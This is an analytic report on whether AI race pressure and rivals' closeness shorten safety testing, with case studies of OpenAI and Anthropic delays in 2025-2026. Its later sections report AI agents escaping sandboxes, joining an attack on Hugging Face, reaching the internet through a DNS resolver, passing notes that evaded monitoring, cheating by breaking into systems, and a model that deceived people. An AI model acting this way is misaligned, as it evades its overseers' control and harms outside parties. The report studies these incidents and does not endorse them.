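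It is unclear how many of the chips arrived. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing was restricting imports. In September 2025, around the time Krishnan was explaining why the United States should sell Nvidia chips to China, Beijing had also told its technology companies to stop buying them. To protect demand for its own chips, China was giving up computing power that its AI developers wanted. That sacrifice is better evidence of its priorities than any speech, and it suggests that Chinese officials share Krishnan's view of how Nvidia's sales affect Huawei.

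The restrictions of November 16 had a different trigger. They look like a reaction to a failure of enforcement, as no Chinese model had just caught up. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) describes a new rule for data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, Iran and Russia. The rule followed a public controversy about Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips. American investigators had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024 in a search for companies diverting chips to China. Earlier in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Lutnick over the issue in the White House Situation Room. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) also describes the change as coming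 amid division within the administration.

Critics in Congress still described the problem in terms of America's lead in AI. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell argues that the country can't keep that lead unless the Commerce Department enforces its own controls. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would give Congress more say over chip exports, had reached negotiations over the annual defence package by November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2026).

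Trump himself seems to want to keep China a fixed distance behind. *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) reports that, when asked that week about Blackwell, Nvidia's current generation of chips, he said he would let China have them in two or three years "because they'll have something else". This combines the two theories, since Nvidia would keep selling in China and American developers would stay about a chip generation ahead. It is uncertain how much of a lead in models this would give them, since a developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

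China chose not to escalate. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that China extended a pause on its export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony while it waited to see how strictly Washington enforced the new rule. President Xi Jinping wanted stable relations before a party congress in 2027, a reason unrelated to AI for holding back in the AI race.

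### How officials answered DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and anyone could check that day how close it was to OpenAI's o1. The strongest reaction in Washington came a week later. By January 27, DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American download chart, and Nvidia had lost about 17% of its market value in a day. That evening, Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry and added that a cheaper way of building AI could be good. The delay suggests that downloads and share prices drew politicians' attention to R1 more than test scores did, although investors took it seriously because of its scores.

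Officials drew different lessons from DeepSeek's R1 model. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, took R1 as proof that the president had been right to revoke President Biden's order on AI safety. He thought the order had held back American companies without regard to whether China would restrict its own. Lutnick, at his confirmation hearing, complained that DeepSeek relied on Nvidia chips and told China to "stop using our tools to compete with us." Six months later he defended selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China. Because of security and privacy concerns, several agencies, including the Navy, told staff not to use DeepSeek.

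The government later made a more careful comparison through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. The Action Plan had asked CAISI to assess how capable rival countries' AI systems were and how widely people used them. At the end of September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with American models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

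| What CAISI measured | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Capability | The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost all of 19 benchmarks, by most in software engineering and cybersecurity |
| Cost of a task | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
| Use | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January |
| Resistance to misuse | With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |

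CAISI looked at three of the four ways of being ahead, leaving out revenue, and avoided the mistake of comparing list prices. Its figure for use is the weakest, because a 1,000% rise from a small base can still be a small share, and a download doesn't show that anybody ran the model. Lutnick's summary was that American AI "dominates", which fits the capability results but not the growth in downloads.

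CAISI's work also made safety a measure on which a country can be ahead. If a rival's model complies with criminals' requests, foreign customers have a reason to buy American models instead, so competition for market share could in principle reward careful developers. This effect would be limited for downloadable models, because a determined user can remove the safeguards from any of them.

### China's targets for adoption

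The Chinese government, unlike the American government, has published numerical targets for AI adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" policy to spread AI through six areas, including science, industry, public services and government. The council wants new AI-equipped devices and AI agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also wants China to have what it calls an intelligent economy and society by 2035.

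Like Krishnan's market share, these targets measure use, but market share is relative, so the United States can gain it only if somebody else loses it. Penetration is measured against a country's own economy, so China and the United States could both reach 90% in the same year. A government that pursued only a penetration target would have no reason to hurry because of a rival's model, and might even welcome the model if it were cheap and open. However, the policy doesn't define which devices count or how often someone must use an agent, so local officials have plenty of room to report success.

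China has pursued capability as well as adoption. AI Plus also calls for better foundation models and more computing power. The third round of the state's chip investment fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In April 2025 Xi told the party leadership that China had to recognize its gaps in AI and become self-reliant in advanced chips and basic software, which suggests that China considers itself behind on capability.

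In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They contrast this with the United States, where a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme in 2024 to build artificial general intelligence. China's import restrictions on Nvidia chips support their reading, since a government that expected a decisive breakthrough within two years would take every chip it could get. But a country short of chips has good reason to say that the contest is about adoption, and Beijing's priorities might be different if Huawei could match Nvidia.

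China has kept regulating AI while pushing for its adoption. AI Plus calls for protection against opaque, unreliable or discriminatory models. Since 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and register before offering many chatbots to the public. Much of that process concerns political content, so it is weak evidence about whether China tests for the dangers that worry AI safety researchers.

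### Britain and the European Union

European governments mostly measure progress in computing power and adoption. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 aims to increase the public computing power available to researchers at least twentyfold by 2030. The EU wants 75% of its businesses to use AI, cloud computing or large-scale data analysis by 2030. Only 13.5% of them used AI in 2024, so the European Commission had reason to worry about being behind on adoption.

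In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's rules for high-risk AI by up to sixteen months. It mentioned competitiveness, but also said that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. Those rules mostly cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Separate duties for developers of the most powerful models had already begun to apply in August.

### Safety rules and the race

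The Trump administration changed American AI safety policy early, mostly citing "dominance", which it didn't define. Axios (2025) described the Action Plan as letting industry move as fast as it wanted to compete globally, in contrast to the Biden administration's focus on safety. The table lists the measure officials cited and, separately, the effect on what developers had to do.

| Act | Measure cited | Direct effect on developers |
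|---|---|---|
| Revoking Biden's AI order, January 2025 | American dominance, undefined | No more duty to report safety tests of the largest models to the government |
| Turning the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, June 2025 | Innovation, and dominance in technical standards | Little, since testing was voluntary before and after |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Dominance, and the danger of China catching up | None until a court or Congress overturns a law |
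| Refusal to slow development, September 2026 | The lead over China | None, since no rule required a slowdown |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None | New voluntary controls and audits |

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day R1 came out, and his party's platform had promised this the previous July. DeepSeek therefore can't have caused the decision, though Sacks could use it to defend the decision afterwards. Companies no longer had a legal duty to report their tests, but they didn't necessarily test less. OpenAI was still publishing test results for GPT-5.2 that December.

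CAISI's new name dropped the word "safety", and when Lutnick announced the change, he complained that national security had been used as a pretext for regulation. But the office kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute four months earlier. In both countries, the change narrowed the range of subjects covered, because security leaves out questions such as bias, but it is less clear that it reduced testing.

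State laws have been harder to remove. In the Action Plan, the White House proposed steering federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI rules, while leaving alone "prudent laws" that didn't restrict innovation too much. Earlier that month, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In November 2025 Trump warned that without a single federal standard China would "easily catch us", and in December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. A 2026 White House proposal would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), but Congress hadn't enacted it by the summer. While the White House was trying to remove state rules, California gave developers new duties under SB 53.

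### Trump's refusal to slow down, and the Accord

Trump responded within days to Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown. Mills reports that he wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeated that he would not stifle or slow the technology. Rendall and colleagues quote another line, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* presents the response as a defence of America's lead over China against executives who wanted stronger restraints on AI.

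Trump didn't say what America was leading in. It led in capability but not in OpenRouter's token counts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead can also leave room for safety work, so America's lead could have been an argument for Amodei's slowdown. Trump concluded that America must compete harder in January 2025, when DeepSeek seemed to have caught up, and that it must not slow down in September 2026, when it was ahead. If he favored the same policy in both cases, America's position probably didn't determine it.

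Two weeks later he did support some safety measures. On September 29 he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

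1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well.
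4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure problems get fixed.

The Accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and wants the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks saw it as companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". Gan expects it to leave the pace of the race unchanged. The Accord sets no limit on capability and no rule for when a company must wait, so a company could comply fully and still release its next model as soon as a rival did.

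The wording about break-ins suggests that accidents during testing prompted the safety agreement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, and none of the four measures of being ahead had changed in a way that would explain the agreement. The accidents may also explain why the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents that same month. Two rivals can both gain from hearing quickly about an escaped model, whichever of them has the better model.

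The government's request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 that summer is also hard to reconcile with a policy of moving as fast as possible. OpenAI lost time against its American rivals as well as its Chinese ones. Officials who talk about winning will apparently accept a short delay when a particular model worries them, even though Trump refused a general slowdown.

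## Whether testing shrinks and releases speed up when rivals are close

To learn whether safety work suffers when rivals are close, one has to count days of testing, published reports, staff and computing power, because a company that has lost a lead can hurry without becoming careless, and a government can loosen its rules without anyone testing less. Few such counts exist, and most of the early ones concern OpenAI, probably because more of its employees talked to journalists.

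### Testing time at OpenAI

OpenAI says it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that for the next big launch, GPT-4o, OpenAI's leaders had set a date in May that left the team testing for dangerous capabilities only one week. The company had invited staff to the launch party before the tests began. A member of the testing team told the paper that a week was enough to finish the tests but that OpenAI was rethinking its approach. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful.

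After speaking to eight people who knew how OpenAI tested its models, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company was giving testers less time. Some had less than a week to test o3, a new reasoning model, when they had previously had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. The testers blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

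| Model | Time for testing | Who counted | Evidence that a rival was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months of safety work | OpenAI | None needed: the slow case |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for dangerous capabilities | OpenAI staff, to The Washington Post | Launch one day before a Google event |
| o1 series, September 2024 | About six weeks for outside experts | OpenAI | None |
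| o3, April 2025 | Under a week for some testers, about three weeks for METR | Financial Times; METR | The testers' opinion |

The table's six months for GPT-4 and one week for GPT-4o measure different things. The six months included training the model to behave better, while the week covered only one team's tests. The times also don't fall steadily. For o1, which came four months after GPT-4o, outside experts had access to successive versions from early August to mid-September. Times also differed within the o3 launch, where one group had three weeks and another had a few days.

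A rival's influence is easiest to suspect in the case of GPT-4o. OpenAI launched it on May 13, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They allege that Altman moved the launch earlier to beat Google, which cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. If documents in the lawsuit confirm this, it will be the clearest example so far of a rival's announcement reducing safety work. The one-week figure seems to come from press reports, so the lawsuit doesn't independently confirm The Washington Post's account.

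The Financial Times also found a gap between what OpenAI had promised and what it did, which is stronger evidence of corner-cutting than the number of days spent testing. OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models, because a criminal could train a model further to bring out dangerous skills that the ordinary version doesn't show. According to the newspaper, it had done so only to a limited extent, with an older and weaker model. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, warned that the company could be underestimating the worst risks. But this testing is expensive and difficult, and OpenAI might have skipped it even without rivals.

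### Late and missing safety reports

A company can test a model without telling anyone what it found. In 2025, three leading developers released models well before publishing safety reports on them, or without publishing one.

| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | February 2, 2025 | 23 days later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | 22 days later |
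| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | 42 days later |

Anyone can check these dates against the companies' own documents, but the reasons behind them are harder to check. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a report because it wasn't a frontier model. Google called the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and said it had already tested the model. If so, only the report was late, not the safety work. None of the companies named a rival as the reason.

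Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 both had gaps in their reporting, and both went straight to first place on widely watched rankings. One might have expected the gaps to come from weak models instead if companies skipped reports because they were falling behind. The developers may have hurried to take the lead, or a company that has just taken the lead may see little to gain from publishing its model's faults. Four cases are too few to distinguish these explanations.

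### What the graders found

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on safety. The grades cover testing, safety frameworks, openness and plans for controlling more powerful systems.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
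| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D | F | D |

DeepSeek released R1 between the first two editions, and OpenAI responded by promising earlier releases. Five of the six grades still rose, including OpenAI's. This is some evidence against a general collapse in safety work under pressure, but not strong evidence, because the institute changed its questions between editions and a company can raise its grade by publishing documents about work it was already doing.

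Another index shows the opposite trend in openness. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what developers disclose about how they build and distribute their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Stanford also made its questions harder and changed the list of companies. More competition could explain the drop, since developers hide their methods from rivals, but so could the harder questions. Both results can be true, because a company can test its models more while revealing less about how it made them.

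### Staff and computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise about resources, pledging 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen sources, that the team had never received that share. OpenAI dissolved the team that month after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint suggests competition for users and revenue more than for benchmark scores.

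Staff numbers are no better documented. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company had once had about 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI and that about 16 remained. This was one person's count, and people move between teams whose names change. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists the head of safety systems and a former leader of AI safety teams among several recent departures from OpenAI. Such losses show that a company has trouble keeping safety staff, but not whether it hired replacements.

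The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that about 2% of AI research papers published from 2017 to 2022 were on safety. That figure covers universities as well as companies and ends before ChatGPT had much effect, so it can't show how the race affected safety research.

The companies have released two newer figures, and both describe increases. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI estimated in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that watching its models for misbehaviour costs roughly 20% of the computing power that those models use while running. If OpenAI had a fixed number of chips for such work, this would leave

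1 / 1.2 ≈ 83%

of them for the models themselves, a loss of about 17%. The estimate covers only the models that OpenAI monitors, so it isn't 20% of everything the company owns, as the 2023 promise was meant to be. No leading company publishes a regular series for safety's share of its staff, chips or budget. Without one, nobody outside can tell whether that share falls when a rival catches up.

### An extra week for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

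Anthropic provides the clearest case of a company testing for longer while competitors were close. In mid-February 2025, days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff told Amodei that the model might help someone make a biological weapon. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Anthropic's testers, who were working with outside biosecurity experts, offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours, in time for the launch, but that Amodei told them they would do a bad job at that speed and should take longer.

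After almost a week they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition. xAI had released Grok 3 a week before Claude 3.7 came out, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 three days after. Anthropic was also closing a funding round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

In this case the staff offered to hurry and the chief executive, who had the most to lose, refused, so executives aren't always the ones who rush. But the story comes mainly from Amodei, who has built his company's reputation on such decisions, and the delay was only a few days. Anthropic's safety policy would have required stronger safeguards if the tests had gone badly, but they didn't, so Amodei never had to decide whether to accept a much longer delay to follow the policy.

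### OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026

The delays of 2026 were longer and followed real accidents. In July thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and stopped research models that could run code or use tools connected to the internet. It let each project resume once its engineers had made it safe. In late July it also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release.

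A second problem came up during tests of Astra, an OpenAI model that had no part in the attack. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says this may be the first time a leading lab has publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

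OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the warning. According to Fortune (2026), Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated critical for hacking. OpenAI never published the original release date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

The company used the time for safety work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that testers had disguised to get past its defences, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, giving models very hard tasks on which they could cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI tested its own model, and part of the improvement probably came from work it had started long before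 August. Still, this is the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI were cutting safety work to regain the lead.

OpenAI's two-week pause began in late July, so it can't have been a response to Anthropic's statement on August 14 that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. Axios presented OpenAI's August 18 announcement as a break with Anthropic, but Anthropic had already stopped some work after three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems. It disclosed this only on September 1. Anthropic had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and kept the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on hold for several weeks. Some product teams stopped developing new features, and engineers had to meet security targets before they could return to their old jobs.

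Both companies therefore slowed part of their work at about the same time, without telling the public or, as far as anyone knows, each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep pacing because each can see what the other is doing, but neither company had that assurance in July. The slowdowns are a small piece of evidence that a serious enough accident can make a company slow down without a promise from its rival.

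Other pressures may have contributed. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) links the slowdown to Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. But politicians and employees were also reacting to the accidents, so these pressures are better seen as part of how an accident leads to a delay than as separate causes.

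### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's new controls failed within weeks. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that turns a website's name into a numerical address. It used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models and said it would resume only after it had checked that the gap was closed and had itself attacked the repaired system. The pause lasted 11 days, from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

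The training pause came at a bad time commercially for OpenAI. On September 22, two days into the pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which later beat GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI could still launch GPT-6 Sol and Luna that day because those models were already finished.

On September 28, Reuters, following The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it deceived people more often and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version, reached customers on November 17, two and a half to seven weeks later than an October launch would have.

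OpenAI's safety explanation for withdrawing GPT-6.1 is believable because it could hurt the company. Most companies would rather call a model unfinished than admit that it deceives people, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. Still, a company might use safety as an excuse to withdraw a disappointing model, and a weak GPT-6.1 would have embarrassed OpenAI so soon after the release of Opus 5.5.

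The decision contrasts with OpenAI's conduct a year earlier, when it launched GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with known regressions in some safety tests. Rivals were close then too, but by the time of the later decision, OpenAI's agents had attacked real companies and its best model could break into well-defended systems.

OpenAI's strongest models also came out more slowly. OpenAI had released a new model every four to eight weeks the previous winter, but GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also released several smaller GPT-6 models in that time, so a count of all launches would suggest that it was speeding up. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

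### Anthropic's six weeks and 14 days

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports his statement that there had been no security incident or credible worry about one. He was ready to extend the delay if necessary. The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when one would expect strong pressure from investors.

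Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the long-run trend of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of lost progress would cost

14 × 42/365 ≈ 1.6 points

which is most of the two-point lead that GPT-6 Astra had over Claude Fable 5.1 in September. But Anthropic didn't stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods on smaller models, and the big run can use those improvements when it starts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every 17 that Anthropic waits. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

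Six weeks may be a real loss to Anthropic if its next product comes out later than a rival's, while the two to three days are the extra time the world has before dangerous AI arrives. Neither figure measures how much safer the next model will be, which was the stated purpose. A company could use six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal without changing when dangerous AI arrives.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. This wait could matter more than the longer delay, because it slows how quickly each model can help build the next. Lifland describes two milestones. The first is AI that can fully automate AI research, and the second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the rapid phase of progress, the median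 estimate is that the first milestone would come about two weeks later and the second about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) does a cruder calculation. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway progress from the point where Anthropic loses control. Waiting 14 days for each generation adds up to 84 days, even if nothing else advances in the meantime. Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate and objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait of 60 to 90 days unless competitors do too. Amodei considers the longer wait sensible but is willing to do only 14 days alone, which is the best evidence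 of racing pressure in the whole episode.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. He adds that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

### Accidents, failed tests and race position

| Delay | Stated trigger | Length | Known cost | Rivals' position |
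|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Fear that it could help make bioweapons | Almost a week of tests | Slightly late release | Close, with new models from xAI and OpenAI |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, from late July 2026 | Hugging Face attack, Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks; largest run held until August 28 | "Great cost and delays", no figure | Anthropic ahead in revenue and also pausing some work |
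| Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Three incidents | Several weeks | About 150 engineers moved, new features postponed | OpenAI behind in revenue and also pausing |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Tests couldn't rule out the Critical level | At most 27 days from warning to launch | Tighter limits on access | Close; Astra then took first place by two points |
| OpenAI's frontier training, September 2026 | An agent reached the internet | 11 days | Competitive cost, no figure | Close; Anthropic released Opus 5.5 during the pause |
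| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | Failed alignment tests | Never released | One product launch | Close, with Opus 5.5 ahead on one index |
| Anthropic's pretraining, announced November 2026 | None; precaution | At least six weeks | 2–3 days' delay to dangerous capabilities | Anthropic first or level |
| Anthropic's waiting period, announced November 2026 | None; precaution | 14 days per model | 2–4 weeks' delay if kept up | Anthropic first or level |

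(OpenAI's description of the September pause as costly comes from OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, which also argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground.)

Six of the eight delays followed an accident or a worrying test. Race position explains their timing much less well, because it hardly changed. The leading companies were within a few points of one another throughout, in quiet months as well as in July and September 2026.

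The closeness of rivals may still explain why the delays were short. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and Anthropic announced the longest training delay of the two companies, at least six weeks. Freedman expected the length and thoroughness of such efforts to depend partly on market pressure and on how difficult it is for a company to check a model's alignment. Testing whether closeness shortens delays would require a comparison with a company that was a year ahead, and no such company exists.

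Both delays without a trigger came from a company at or near the top, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' model and Anthropic's conditional promise to delay when it is leading. But Amodei announced both in the same essay, so they count as one case.

The table is also biased because it includes only the delays that companies chose to reveal, and they have more reason to announce a delay for safety than one for poor performance. It leaves out accidents that didn't lead to a delay. After July, OpenAI admitted to dozens of other incidents, including attacks that affected government websites. Some agents had been passing notes to one another for months before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's monitoring didn't flag this, so the company couldn't pause in response.

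### Why a shorter test may not be a worse one

Even an accurate count of testing days is hard to interpret. Suppose a company has 100 tests for each new model. Its staff run five a day by hand on the first model, which takes 20 working days. For the second model they automate the tests, run 50 a day and finish in two days, with no loss of safety. The third model can also hack well-defended systems, so experts have to run 20 more tests by hand, at one a day, which brings the total to 22 days. The company now tests for longer and more thoroughly than it did at the start, but a journalist comparing the second model with the third would report that testing time had grown elevenfold.

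Some of Astra's extra weeks also came from the model's abilities and would have been necessary even if OpenAI had no rivals. Because OpenAI rated the model critical, the company had to show that it could prevent both misuse by criminals and unauthorized actions by the model, during development as well as after release. OpenAI's defence of its short tests in 2025 may be partly right, but it would be more convincing if the company published the list of tests it ran before and after it automated them.

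New laws in California and the European Union make it harder to compare safety reports across years. OpenAI adopted a separate governance framework in May 2026 to show how its practices meet these laws' requirements (OpenAI, 2026). If reports came out more promptly in 2026 than in 2025, the laws could be the reason, and competition might still have been pushing companies to delay them.

The most serious problem is that testing before release may be the wrong thing to count. Alan Chan of the research organization GovAI told reporters in September that models in use inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) adds his view that companies' published tests may not match how they use their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had run models without their usual safeguards during the tests that led to the summer's break-ins.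 OpenAI acknowledged that before July it hadn't monitored every training run in which models used tools.

Racing pressure could therefore reduce safety during training, if a company delays monitoring or isolating its models because that work slows research. Nobody has shown that this is why OpenAI's monitoring had gaps. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* has since proposed that developers be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If these documents were dated, an auditor could check whether a company did less of this safety work in the weeks after a rival overtook it.

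## Whether talk of parity or losing changes what is done

Parity rhetoric is public talk that a rival has caught up, is about to, or is winning, and it can spread whether or not it is true. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a June survey of 3,488 American adults. 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% called the two countries equal, and 33% weren't sure. Pew didn't specify which measure it meant. American companies had the most capable models that month, but Chinese models had overtaken American ones in tokens on OpenRouter in May.

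People make three claims about this talk, and each needs different evidence:

- The talk reflects a race that already exists, and companies and governments would behave the same way without it.
- The talk creates a race or hardens one, because each side comes to expect the other to race.
- The talk is a lobbying tool, which changes the rules that companies face but not what their laboratories do.

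### Whether naming a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a higher chance of conflict. They looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation instead. They also accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

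Ó hÉigeartaigh's later work is more sceptical. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the existing race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mostly between American companies.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article whose author wrote a research paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives some of the evidence. China's AI Plus policy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one national project. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and China's March 2026 five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop it. So calling the race a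 "fiction" is too strong for the companies, even if it fits the government.

Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, which could make it self-fulfilling. Transformer reports one sign of this from a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, shortly after the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but if it is right, American talk could weaken Chinese safety work even if neither country's models change.

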